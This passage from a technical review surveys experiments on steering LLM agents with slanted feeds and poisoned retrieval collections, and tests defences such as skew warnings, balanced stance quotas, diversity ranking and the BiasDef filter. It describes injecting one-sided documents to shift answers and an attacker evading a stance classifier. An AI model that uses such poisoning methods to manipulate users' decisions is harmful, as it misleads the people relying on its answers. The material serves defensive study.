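A fifth forecast, for LFM2.5's decision on office spending, had the right size but the wrong direction, with +0.20 on the short test and −0.30 on the full feed. The rank correlation, calculated separately for each model from Usman's figures, is about 0.9 for Granite 4 and Apertus but only about 0.3 for LFM2.5. The short test raised no false alarms among the five combinations with small gaps on the full feed. A large result on the short test is therefore a good reason to worry about an agent, but a small one does not rule out a problem. With OpenAI's Codex agents, by contrast, the short test overstated the response to a full set of documents.

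Two of the missed combinations have positive full gaps, so the feed pushed the agent away from the side the feed favoured. Apertus gave attendance less weight in performance reviews after office-selected posts than after remote-selected ones. Triedman and Shmatikov found similar reversals with arguments written by people, on at least one issue for four of their models. In the largest reversal, arguments against banning TikTok moved Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% towards supporting a ban. A defence that assumes slanted sets always move an agent towards the side they favour would correct these cases in the wrong direction.

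### Warnings and balanced sets across seven models

In the main test of the defences, in October, Usman gave each model a fixed set of documents with the question, as in retrieval-augmented generation, instead of having it scroll through a feed. The test used the same six workplace questions and added four models to the three above: Z.ai's GLM-4.7, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

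The effect occurred even without scrolling or reacting. In five of the seven models, the gap was larger with the fixed set than with the feed. The average gap was 0.60 with the fixed set and 0.48 with the feed.

The warning stated that "an untrusted ranking system selected and ordered these documents" and that it "may have intentionally overrepresented one viewpoint". It then added an instruction whose last few words are closer to a reminder than to a warning: "Treat prevalence as unrepresentative and assess each claim on its merits."

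The table gives each gap without its minus sign. All the average gaps ran in the selector's direction. A negative reduction means that the model was easier to steer after the warning.

| Model | Gap without warning | Gap with warning | Reduction from warning | Shift from unaided answer after a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 1.017 | 0.842 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Apertus | 0.558 | 0.517 | 0.042 | 0.283 |
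| GLM-4.7 | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.008 | 0.133 |
| LFM2.5 | 0.108 | 0.067 | −0.008 | 0.358 |
| Nemotron 3 | 0.825 | 0.842 | −0.017 | 0.117 |
| Granite 4 | 0.817 | 0.858 | −0.042 | 0.242 |

(LFM2.5's row looks inconsistent because its gaps ran in different directions on different questions. They partly cancel in the two gap columns, while the reduction uses their absolute sizes.)

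On average, the warning reduced the gap by 0.025, or about 4%, with a p-value of 0.281. Nearly all of this reduction came from OLMo 3, and the average reduction in the other six models was zero. Some of the changes in individual models were tiny. With 20 runs of each of six questions, the 0.008 change for GPT-OSS-20B corresponds to a single decision moving by one step.

Warnings did not consistently help the models that were easiest to steer. OLMo 3, the easiest, improved, but Nemotron 3 and Granite 4, which had the next largest gaps, both got slightly worse.

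The warning may have failed because it addressed the wrong error. It was an instruction not to infer anything from how common a view was. But five documents produced an average gap of 0.42 across the seven models, nearly as large as the 0.48 after the full feed. If the models had been relying on how common a view was, forty more documents on the same side should have widened the gap far more. They seem to have responded to the arguments themselves, and a model that assesses each argument on its merits, as instructed, still has only one side's arguments to assess. Unlike the rating question in the legal experiments, the warning did not prompt the models for the missing case.

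The October result does not directly overturn the June one. Llama 3.2-3B, the model that the June warning had helped, was not among the seven models tested in October, and the June warning came before a scrolling feed. But the October result removes the reason to expect that a warning that worked on Llama will work on another model.

Each question has only one balanced set, with no opposite set to compare it with, so Usman instead measured how far the balanced set moved each model from the answer it gave with nothing to read. The shifts ranged from 0.117 to 0.483 of a step, which means that balanced input did not restore the models' unaided answers.

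The balanced set still moved several models' answers less than one-sided sets did. If two opposite sets leave a model's answers 0.82 apart, those answers must be at least 0.41 from its unaided answer on average, so half the gap is the minimum average shift from one-sided input. The balanced set moved Nemotron 3 by 0.117 and Granite 4 by 0.242, both well under their minimums. The shifts for GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7 were also below theirs. For OLMo 3 and Apertus, the balanced shift was about equal to the minimum, so the comparison doesn't show whether balanced input moved them less.

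LFM2.5, by contrast, had a balanced shift of 0.358, more than three times its directional gap. Reading about office work at all changed its answers more than the choice of side did, so a developer who looked only at the gap would mistakenly call the model stable.

The smallest shifts may be mostly noise. Usman averaged the absolute size of each shift, so random variation between runs adds to the average instead of cancelling out. If a model's decisions varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 of a step, two sets of 20 runs under identical conditions would differ by about 0.10 on average. The 0.117 for GLM-4.7 and Nemotron 3 is barely above that, but the same variation could not account for OLMo 3's 0.483.

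### One topic, short posts and three options

All the October figures on defences concern remote work. The six questions drew on the same evidence, so they are not independent tests, and a model's settled view of office life would affect its answers to all of them. The June experiments also covered basic income and computer security, but Usman reported only the effects of the one-sided feed on those topics, not of the defences. Triedman and Shmatikov covered 107 issues with balanced, one-sided and three-to-one sets of arguments, so their work is a better guide to how much the effect varies by subject.

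A typical post in the matched pool is also only two sentences of general praise, with no figures or source. Real documents contain evidence that might change a model's position further, and might justify the change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on books and other publications of a known political leaning, up to 80,000 words at a time. After reading, the models changed their stated position on 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 27.2% (Grok 4) of questions. Their choices of tools in practical tasks also shifted, by 9.1% to 25.6%. So one-sided reading can influence larger models too, and the text need not be machine-written. These results don't show whether a warning would work better or worse against a long book than against fifty short posts.

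Usman is the sole author of both versions. The October tests had written plans fixed in advance, and the code and individual decisions are public, including those from an incomplete earlier run. After the run, Usman corrected a problem with how the analysis program for the matched comparison filtered topics, and documented the change. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but this does not replace having another group run the experiment with its own posts and questions.

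The format of the decision may matter most. The agent had to return one of three letters and could not decline, qualify its answer or ask for more information. In the October feed runs, its instructions also described it as an undecided professional who dislikes extremism, which favours the middle option before it sees any posts. Usman reports that in earlier experiments, small changes to the final question could hide or reveal a feed's effect. Free-text answers would be hard to score consistently. In an exploratory test by Usman and Williamson, two language models judged the stance of agents' posts and agreed on only 43.6% of them.

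Another difficulty is that option A was always the office, B hybrid work and C remote work. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and swapped the labels in half of the runs. Some models kept choosing the same letter after the swap, which reversed their decision. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on all 18 dilemmas when it had little room to reason, and on 22% of them with reasoning enabled. Usman turned reasoning off in most of the open-weight models.

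A preference for one letter partly cancels out of the directional gap because it affects the answers after both feeds. But a model that always answers B has a gap of zero, so in the results it looks like a model that no selector can influence. The two Qwen models that chose hybrid almost every time in June may have had a steady view on office work or a steady preference for the letter B. The same uncertainty applies to Gemma 4, which answered B in every defended run. Rotating the options between runs and counting how often a model picks the same letter after its meaning changes would distinguish these explanations.

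## Retrieval experiments that fix the share of each side

Usman's October tests covered one topic and gave each question a single balanced set, so they could not show whether balancing makes a model harder to push in either direction. Yang and colleagues tested this with 210 contested questions on 42 topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. They slanted the same document collection each way in turn, and measured the effect of balancing separately from the effect of an added instruction.

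### Adding true documents to one side

The collection held about 52,000 documents, most of which had nothing to do with the questions. It included 738 supporting and 740 opposing arguments from ProCon, and 420 neutral documents from Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues then added two, four, five or seven short documents per topic, all on the same side and written by a language model from sourced material. Seven documents per topic came to 294, less than 1% of the collection but 18.9% of the ProCon material on an average topic.

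The retriever made the slant worse. At the 18.9% level, injected documents took 35% of the five places in the model's context when they supported the proposition and 28% when they opposed it. This may be partly because a model wrote the injected documents. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, cite earlier research suggesting that retrievers tend to favour model-written text.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question in three to five sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled each answer as for, neutral or against. With no documents injected, the stance score was +0.043, close to neutral. At an injected share of 6.4%, the score was +0.115 with supporting documents and −0.129 with opposing ones. It moved further from neutral with every increase in the share, reaching +0.373 and −0.325 at 18.9%.

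### Separating the quota from the instruction

The defence described in the opening section sets a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, as labelled by a classifier. It also includes an instruction to weigh both sides equally and, when the question is contested, not to "adopt one side's framing".

The table shows each part alone and both together, at the 18.9% share. The last column is the directional gap between the two scores.

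| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Score, supporting documents injected | Score, opposing documents injected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |
| Top five documents and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 | 0.547 |
| Balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 | 0.115 |
| Balanced five and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 | 0.005 |

Balancing alone closed 84% of the gap, and the instruction alone closed 22%. The instruction did especially little against opposing documents, moving the score by 0.034. At the 14.4% share, it moved the score by 0.130 after supporting documents and 0.019 after opposing ones.

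However, the experiment gave the instruction little chance to work by itself. The basic prompt required the model to ground every claim in the documents and forbade it to refuse or to say that the documents were insufficient. So even if the model detected that one side was missing, it could not argue that side from memory or report the gap. The instruction might work better in an agent that is allowed to do either.

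When added to a balanced set, the instruction seems to have offset a small lean towards "yes" that the injected documents did not cause. Yang and colleagues tried four injected shares in each direction. With balancing alone, all eight scores were slightly above zero, even when the injected documents opposed the proposition, and adding the instruction lowered all eight. The lean may have come from the model, the judge or the way the retriever ranks documents.

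The combined defence brought the score closer to zero in all eight cases, by between 0.106 and 0.350. At the lowest share, 6.4%, neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.176).

### Other models, cost and quality

Yang and colleagues repeated the 18.9% test on four more models, with both parts of the defence switched on or off together.

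| Model | Supporting documents injected, before → after defence | Opposing documents injected, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 → +0.063 | −0.424 → −0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 → +0.045 | −0.095 → +0.019 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 → +0.053 | −0.353 → −0.005 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 → +0.058 | −0.314 → +0.043 |

The directional gap fell by at least 88% in every model. The result is unclear only for Gemma 4 with opposing documents, which had shifted the model so little that the defence had little to correct. After reading supporting documents, all four models still leaned slightly in the documents' favour, and the confidence interval excluded zero for three of them. These runs did not test the quota and the instruction separately, so the evidence that the quota produces most of the effect comes only from Claude Opus 4.8.

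The classifier takes little time to run on a graphics processor (see the opening section). On an ordinary processor, labelling 20 documents took about 0.95 seconds, or 16% of the time the main model needed to write an answer. Labelling all 50, which is necessary only when a category has too few documents, took 3.8 seconds, or 65%.

The defence did not appear to make answers worse when nobody had injected anything. GPT-5.4 rated pairs of answers blind, and its average score for coverage of the arguments was 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it. Its scores for accuracy and support from the sources barely differed. Two people who rated 50 of the pairs also scored the defended answers higher on coverage, by 0.35 and 0.43 points, though the difference in GPT-5.4's scores for the same pairs was larger, at 0.74.

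A gain in coverage is unsurprising, because the raters looked for relevant arguments from both answers' documents and the balanced set was chosen to include both sides. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the ratings cannot detect false balance, where equal treatment makes a weak case look as good as a strong one.

### Slanted answers behind a neutral average

Slanted answers can cancel out and average to a stance score near zero, so it helps to know how many answers took a side. The confidence intervals give a rough idea, because a wide interval around an average near zero means many answers did.

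With both defences and supporting documents injected, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.024, with an interval from −0.067 to +0.113. An interval that wide would imply that about 43% of the answers took a side if the five questions on each topic were independent, or about 9% if the five answers on a topic always agreed. The same calculation for Gemma 4 gives between 2% and 7%. Gemma 4's average therefore seems to reflect mostly neutral answers, while the average for Claude Opus 4.8 also includes a noticeable number of one-sided answers that cancel out.

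A user reads one answer, not the average of 210. If a company asks an agent a single policy question and the answer leans one way, an opposite lean in the answer to someone else's question doesn't help the company.

GPT-5-mini labelled the answers. Yang and colleagues compared its labels with reference labels for 50 answers, and 45 matched. Another model had suggested the reference labels, which an author then reviewed. All 50 answers came from runs without injected documents, so the check does not cover the answers that matter most, those written under attack or with the instruction. Because the instruction asks for a balanced answer and the labels measure balance, a model could improve its score by adding a sentence about the debate while keeping the same slant elsewhere.

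### Fewer injected documents, more slant

A system could try to avoid one-sided input without classifying stances at all. Yang and colleagues compared their quota with two simpler ways of choosing five documents from the top 20. One was to choose at random. The other was maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a common method of diversity ranking that picks documents one at a time and avoids repetition. In this test, it chose the document with the highest value of:

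0.5 × similarity to the question − 0.5 × similarity to the closest document already chosen

None of the runs in this comparison used the instruction.

| How the five documents were chosen | Score, supporting injected | Score, opposing injected | Injected documents among the five (supporting / opposing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| At random | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
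| Diversity ranking | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

Diversity ranking let in the fewest injected documents, whether they supported or opposed the proposition. But when they opposed it, diversity ranking left a clear slant of −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the quota. When they supported it, the two methods' results were too close to tell apart. Counting injected documents is a misleading way to measure slant because the collection's original documents take sides too, so removing an injected document does not help if its replacement argues the same way.

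Diversity ranking measures similarity of content, which is a poor guide to stance because two documents on the same side can make quite different arguments. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that when two opposed documents use almost the same words, the method may reject the second as a repeat of the first.

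It can also achieve variety by choosing off-topic text. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested it on hotel reviews, with questions about particular features such as the pool or breakfast. Only 14% of the reviews it chose discussed the feature asked about, compared with 40% for ordinary ranking.

Wu and Saxena ran a similar attack on 452 controversial questions, using true but one-sided passages. They also found that diversity ranking helped only partly, reducing the shift in the answers by about a third. Their own filter, BiasDef, reduced the shift by 84% in the same test, and by factors of 2.5 to 8.6 across other models and datasets.

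BiasDef places each passage on a scale from one stance to the other, rather than counting sides, using a language model's numerical representation of the text. It then looks for the level of relevance above which the mix of stances changes most sharply, and discards every passage above it. This works because an attacker wants the injected passages to rank highly and lean strongly one way, and that combination makes them stand out. But the filter discards highly relevant passages even when there is no attack, which lowered the share of relevant passages it retrieved from 0.64 to 0.56. It also took an average of 465 milliseconds, about five times as long as the quota's classifier on a graphics processor, though the two teams used different equipment.

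BiasDef is meant to restore the mix that existed before the attack, whereas the quota is meant to give the sides equal space whatever the collection looked like. If the original collection favoured one side, BiasDef's results would still favour that side even if it worked perfectly.

### When documents are missing or mislabelled

The system can fill the quota only if the collection contains documents of every kind. For the question of whether selling birth control over the counter is wise, the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50, so the system added a third supporting one. The answer favoured the proposition with or without the defence. The same shortage occurred in 10 of 420 cases (2.4%), all on two topics that lacked neutral documents.

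All of these cases had both supporting and opposing documents, because ProCon exists to present both sides. The experiment therefore never tested the method where it is most likely to fail, which is when one side is missing. If there were no opposing documents, the system would choose two supporting documents and one neutral one, then fill the last two places by rank. The set meant to be balanced could then contain four supporting documents and no opposing ones.

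Real collections can have gaps of this kind. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a public information service whose curated collection stopped in 2013. The service left 59% of questions about positions in an ongoing debate unanswered. Searching the open web filled most of the gaps, but 25% to 58% of the reviewed web answers, depending on question type, relied on at least one source flagged as a problem in the evaluation.

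Developers can't rely on a retriever to find the missing side on request, even when it exists. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) prompted three retrieval models to find arguments supporting or attacking a claim. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Re-ranking the results with a second model reduced this error only to 38.5%.

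Training on pairs of opposed arguments cut the error to 2%. But on another set of arguments, it raised the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. The trained model had learned to give more weight to words such as "supports" and "refutes" and less to the subject. Sparacino and colleagues reduced this tendency in the stronger models by training them on more varied data, including arguments rewritten to take the opposite side.

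Even when documents from both sides are available, the classifier has to recognise which side each one takes. On topics it had not seen in training, it correctly identified the stance of 90.5% of the injected documents. However, each set contained five documents, and at least one was mislabelled in 30.5% of cases with supporting documents injected and 23.3% of cases with opposing ones.

The defence failed on one question about electronic voting machines. Two injected documents supported the machines by attacking online voting as a disaster. The classifier labelled both as opposing because of their hostile tone, although the hostility was aimed at online voting. They filled the two opposing places, so the model received four supporting documents, one neutral document and no opposing ones. The defence increased the number of injected documents the model received from three to four, even though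 seven genuine opposing documents were available in the top 20.

Labelling errors did limited damage across the whole test. With both parts of the defence, answers to questions with a mislabelled document leaned further towards the injected side by 0.011 in one direction and 0.132 in the other, and neither difference was statistically clear. With the quota alone and opposing documents injected, the difference was 0.237 and its interval excluded zero. But nobody wrote these documents to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the quota could argue for one option by condemning another, and might cause far more errors.

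### Equal numbers or true proportions

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used questions with two correct answers, such as the birth year of Michael Jordan, a name shared by the basketball player and a professor. One answer always had one supporting document, and the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3 70B became up to 8% less likely to give both answers and no wrong one. Both answers were in the context, so the model was overlooking the one with fewer documents. The drop was smaller when a separate copy of the model read each document.

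For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected about nine web documents for each of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions. Four models agreed with the majority of the documents 68% to 73% of the time, but reading the documents changed only 10% to 22% of their initial answers. The models often agreed with the majority before reading anything, so the high agreement doesn't show that the majority usually decided the answer.

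Naphade then gave the models only documents that contradicted their unaided answers. Separate documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77%. Repeating an argument can be more persuasive than adding new ones, and a quota that counts documents may give one side two places for the same argument. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, repetition had an advantage only after the first two documents. Repetition may therefore matter little when each side has two places, but a system with a larger quota should remove near-copies before counting.

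Models that started with one document on each side needed more additional documents before they changed their answers. Document order still had an effect. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original view when the document that agreed with it came first. A balanced set in a fixed order, such as supporting documents always first, could therefore still tilt answers slightly.

Agrawal and colleagues question whether equal numbers are the right aim. They want a system to represent opinions in proportion to how common they are, partly to avoid giving fringe views too much space. In their experiments, a language model labelled reviews and forum posts by opinion and subject before a retriever searched them. The retrieved sets came 18% to 48% closer to the mix of opinion in the collection, and five human judges preferred the resulting answers in 79.2% of 48 comparisons.

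Thakur and colleagues label each document on a seven-point scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive), then choose documents whose distribution of labels is as close as possible to that of the whole collection. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of documents that would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match, multiplied by how far each would have to move.

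A fixed quota does well by this measure when opinion is divided fairly evenly, but poorly when most reviews agree. Suppose, for example, that 60% of a hotel's reviews score +20 and 40% score −20. A set containing only positive reviews has a distance of 16, because 40% of it would have to move 40 points. A quota of two positive reviews, two negative and one neutral has a distance of 4. But if 90% of the hotel's reviews are positive, the all-positive set has a distance of 4 and the quota has a distance of 16.

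On three collections of reviews and forum posts, versions of the proportional method suited to each collection reduced this distance by 43%, 80% and 69% compared with ordinary ranking. On the hotel reviews, the method did no worse than ordinary ranking even when half the labels were wrong. The benefit to the final answers was less consistent. In 156 comparisons judged by a panel of five models, answers from one version of the method won 51, those from ordinary ranking won eight, and 97 were ties.

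Proportional selection is a weaker defence against someone who adds documents to the collection, because the additions change the proportions it aims to match. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the original arguments were split almost evenly. With the added supporting documents making up 18.9% of the new total, a proportional system would aim for about 59% supporting and 41% opposing, which is still a milder slant than ordinary ranking would produce.

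Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers are not a fair sample of customers, and suggest taking the target from an outside source such as a survey. An attacker who controls only the documents could not change that target. But for a policy question, a survey measures how many people hold a view, which may have little to do with the strength of the evidence for it.

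## What warnings and reminders do to a model's decisions

Warnings and instructions alone had little effect in the experiments with simulated feeds and retrieved documents. Usman's warning closed about 4% of the directional gap on average, and Yang and colleagues' instruction closed 22% when used without a balanced set. But the two texts had different content, and a developer could write many others.

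A skew warning is about how the documents were selected. A misinformation warning is that the documents may be false, and the model can respond by checking each claim against what it already knows. A reminder gives no information about the documents, so an ideal reader would give the same answer with or without it. If a reminder changes a model's answers, either the model was handling the documents badly before, or the reminder changed something else.

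### Workplace decisions and unrelated reports

Zheng and colleagues tested a reminder on 24 everyday workplace decisions, each with a cautious option and a less cautious one. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding 80 sets of greeting cards, and the model chooses whether to try it on ten sets first or use it on all 80. They used five open-weight models: Gemma 4 E4B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3. Each model answered every question 120 times per condition, across six prompt layouts and both orders of the options.

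In some runs, the model first read a report of about 300 words on events elsewhere. For the greeting-card question, this was an insurer's digest of records from small factories, repair depots and workshops. In the negative version, new procedures looked sound at first but failed over a long run, while in the positive version they kept working. A language model wrote both versions, each with a statement that the records are not recommendations for any particular workplace.

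The reports are at best weak evidence about folding cards, but reports like these changed the models' decisions considerably. With nothing extra to read, the models chose the less cautious option 42.67% of the time. Negative reports lowered that rate by 14.08 percentage points, and positive reports raised it by 21.54.

The negative report about procedures contains its own skew warning, a note that the records "overrepresent insured losses". Zheng and colleagues did not test a version without that line, so its effect is unknown.

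### A reminder that moved the baseline

They then added one sentence to the prompt: "When using external information, evaluate it critically." The effect of the negative reports shrank from −14.08 to −8.85 points, or about 37%, but this reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .067). The effect of the positive reports did not shrink. It was +21.54 points without the reminder and +22.86 with it.

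Part of the reduction seen with the reminder on negative reports comes from the fall in the unaided rate mentioned in the opening section. A developer who tested only those reports might therefore credit the reminder with removing more than a third of the problem.

| What the models read | Less cautious choices, no reminder | Less cautious choices, with reminder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
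| No report | 42.67% | 34.21% | −8.46 |
| Negative report | 28.59% | 25.36% | −3.23 |
| Positive report | 64.21% | 57.07% | −7.14 |

The rate after a negative report fell by 3.23 points, because the unaided rate fell by 8.46 points while the effect of the report shrank by 5.23 points, from 14.08 to 8.85 (−8.46 + 5.23 = −3.23). Models that had read about failures became even more cautious, which is the direction the report had already pushed them. The report's effect looks smaller because the models that had read nothing moved further.

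Whether the reminder counts as protection depends on which unaided answer is the baseline. Against the original baseline of 42.67%, the reminder made the models less accurate to that baseline after a negative report, increasing their distance from it from 14.08 to 17.31 points. After a positive report it seemed to help, reducing the distance from 21.54 to 14.40 points. Against the new baseline of 34.21%, both conclusions reverse.

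On these figures, the directional gap, which needs no baseline, fell 11%, from 35.62 points to 31.71. That is a much smaller improvement than 37%, and it came entirely from three of the five models.

| Model | Gap without reminder | Gap with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19.10 | 19.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29.27 | 29.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.41 | 34.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.00 | 37.88 |
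| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.31 | 37.52 |

None of the 24 decisions has a correct answer, so these results cannot show whether the extra caution was an improvement. A model can become both less responsive to its prompt and less accurate, as Jhang (2026) found in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using probability problems that do have correct answers. Asking for answers on a smaller scale made the model's answers match cues in the prompt far less often, but they also fell further from the true probabilities.

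### Where the instruction goes

The figures above are averages across two placements of the reminder. In half the runs, Zheng and colleagues put it in the system or developer message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In the other half, they put it at the start of the user's message, just before the question.

The reminder had more effect beside the question than in the system message. It cut the effect of negative reports by 7.26 points beside the question and 3.19 points in the system message, but it also lowered the unaided rate more, by 12.31 points compared with 4.61. The larger drop in the unaided rate does not explain the whole difference, because the reminder also closed about 19% of the directional gap beside the question and only about 3% in the system message. The estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the 7.26-point reduction runs from 1.63 to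 13.75 points.

Instructions unrelated to evidence can also change how much negative reports affect the model. Four of the six prompt layouts told the model to answer only with a letter. When that instruction was in the system message instead of the question, the effect of negative reports was about 7.5 points smaller, a bigger difference than the 5.23 points from the reminder. Anyone testing a warning therefore needs to keep the rest of the prompt fixed, or the effect of a layout change could be mistaken for a successful defence.

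### Opposing opinions from Reddit

Zheng and colleagues tested a different reminder using opinions from Reddit. The models answered 15 questions about invented situations, covering buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work. Before each question, the model read a real passage supporting one of the two options. One poster wanted to own a house because they liked fixing things themselves, and another loved renting because they no longer had to worry about clearing snow or leaves. These preferences are reasonable but give little help in deciding what would suit the person in the question.

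The reminder was "Please remain objective when answering this question." The table shows the directional gap between the two opinions, in percentage points.

| Topic | Gap without reminder | Gap with reminder | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55.54 | 46.50 | 16.3% |
| Energy | 39.93 | 32.13 | 19.5% |
| Work | 27.83 | 23.65 | 15.0% |

The reductions are similar across the three topics, and changes in the baseline cannot explain them, but at least four-fifths of each average gap remains. Individual models varied much more than the averages suggest. On housing, Gemma's gap fell from 55.4 points to 38.8, while Llama's stayed at about 66. On work, Llama's gap rose from 28.1 points to 31.2.

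The pattern was reversed for the first reminder, which closed 17% of the gap for Llama and none of it for Gemma. The wording might explain the reversal, but so might the questions, because Zheng and colleagues tested each reminder on only one set of tasks. Their results therefore do not show whether "critically" works better than "objective".

The Reddit experiment also exposes a weakness in using the unaided answer as a baseline. Instead of an opinion, some models received a neutral passage on the topic, such as definitions of workplace terms. On the work questions, these passages raised the preference for remote work by an average of 7.87 points, although the interval (−2.19 to 16.61) includes zero. If mentioning a topic can shift an answer, part of an opinion's apparent effect may come from the mention of the topic rather than from the opinion's argument.

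### Warnings that a document may be false

A misinformation warning produced a larger improvement than any other text considered here, but the test suited it unusually well. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) paired multiple-choice questions with persuasive false paragraphs. One argued that Virginia was the first US state (it was Delaware). For the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, they measured how often it switched to the paragraph's wrong answer.

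The system message included a warning to "choose the option based on your own knowledge" if the document appeared to contain incorrect information. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, one of the study's three question sets. The starting rates are averages over three ways of presenting the paragraph.

| Model | Switched to the false answer, no warning | Relative change with warning |
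|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | −69.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | −20.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | Little change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | Little change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | Little change |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | Little change |

Han and colleagues report the two reductions as percentage points, but the formula in their appendix defines a relative change. The GPT-4o figure has to be relative, since a rate of 44% cannot fall by 69 points. The warning would therefore have cut the rate to about 14% for GPT-4o, but only to about 60% for GPT-4o mini. All six models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

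The original prompt may have exaggerated the warning's benefit. It told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", so a model that repeated the false claim was partly following instructions. The warning allowed the model to depart from the document. A model that was already allowed to do so might benefit less from the warning.

Distrusting the documents was also always the right policy in Han and colleagues' experiment, because every document was false and the model already knew the answer to every question that counted. The experiment did not include accurate documents on questions that the model gets wrong by itself, which would be needed to test whether a warning makes models reject sound evidence. The risk is plausible, because a document that corrects a model's mistake will look wrong to the model, which would then keep its mistake by following the warning. Something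 similar happened in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, where people held on to more of their economic misconceptions after a warning about political bias.

Han and colleagues also found that the position of the false paragraph mattered. GPT-4o adopted the false answer on 55.6% of the Natural Questions items when the paragraph arrived in its own user message, 48.1% when it was in the same message as the question, and 27.6% when it appeared as an earlier reply from the assistant. Most of the other models were also more susceptible to a separate user message than to an assistant reply, but Qwen2.5 was slightly more susceptible to the assistant reply.

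### Telling a model to ignore something

An instruction can also name a particular influence and tell the model to disregard it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tried this with news outlets. They asked models to pick one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices shifted noticeably, so the models were responding to the name as well as the text.

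Telling the models not to favour any news source did little to reduce their preference for certain outlets and sometimes strengthened it. Removing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially.

The same researchers had more success with instructions that specified what to look for. When GPT-4.1-Nano chose between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. A prompt about delivery time raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. Khan and colleagues see no contradiction between the shopping and news results. The shopping prompts gave the model a criterion to apply, while the news prompt was an instruction to suppress a preference, with no other basis for choosing.

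Research on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen beforehand, has found similar results. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to 11 models. For some questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway. Other questions began with an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. Between 22% and 61% of the questions produced clear anchoring, depending on the model, and none of the remedies tested eliminated it. Jhang cites an experiment by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the number.

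Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering worked slightly better. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), this reduced anchoring on all five test questions, but by an average of only 0.015 on the study's bias score. With so few questions, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057).

Longer reasoning made no difference to anchoring in that study. Huang and colleagues had found the least anchoring in models that reason at length, but the models they compared also differed in size and training. Zheng and colleagues instead compared a single model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on increased the effect of positive workplace reports from 31.25 to 54.79 points. The effect of negative reports also seemed to grow, from 24.38 to 30.21 points, but that difference could be due to chance. Asking a model to think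 harder about a report may therefore make it rely on the report more.

### A disclaimer against a counterclaim

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, directly compared a general statement with a specific one. Five models chose between two products that met the same known requirements, one from a retailer the model usually favoured and one from a retailer it usually avoided. The shopper had also specified a price, but the listings did not give one, and models sometimes justified choosing the favoured retailer by assuming it was cheap.

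The general statement was a disclaimer that the source had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price". The specific statement was a counterclaim that the avoided retailer usually sells cheap products. Both statements were in the system message. In a third test, Song and colleagues added the missing information, giving both listings the same acceptable price.

| Model | Chose the favoured retailer | Change with disclaimer | Change with counterclaim | Change with price added |
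|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | −1.1 | −17.1 | −3.9 |
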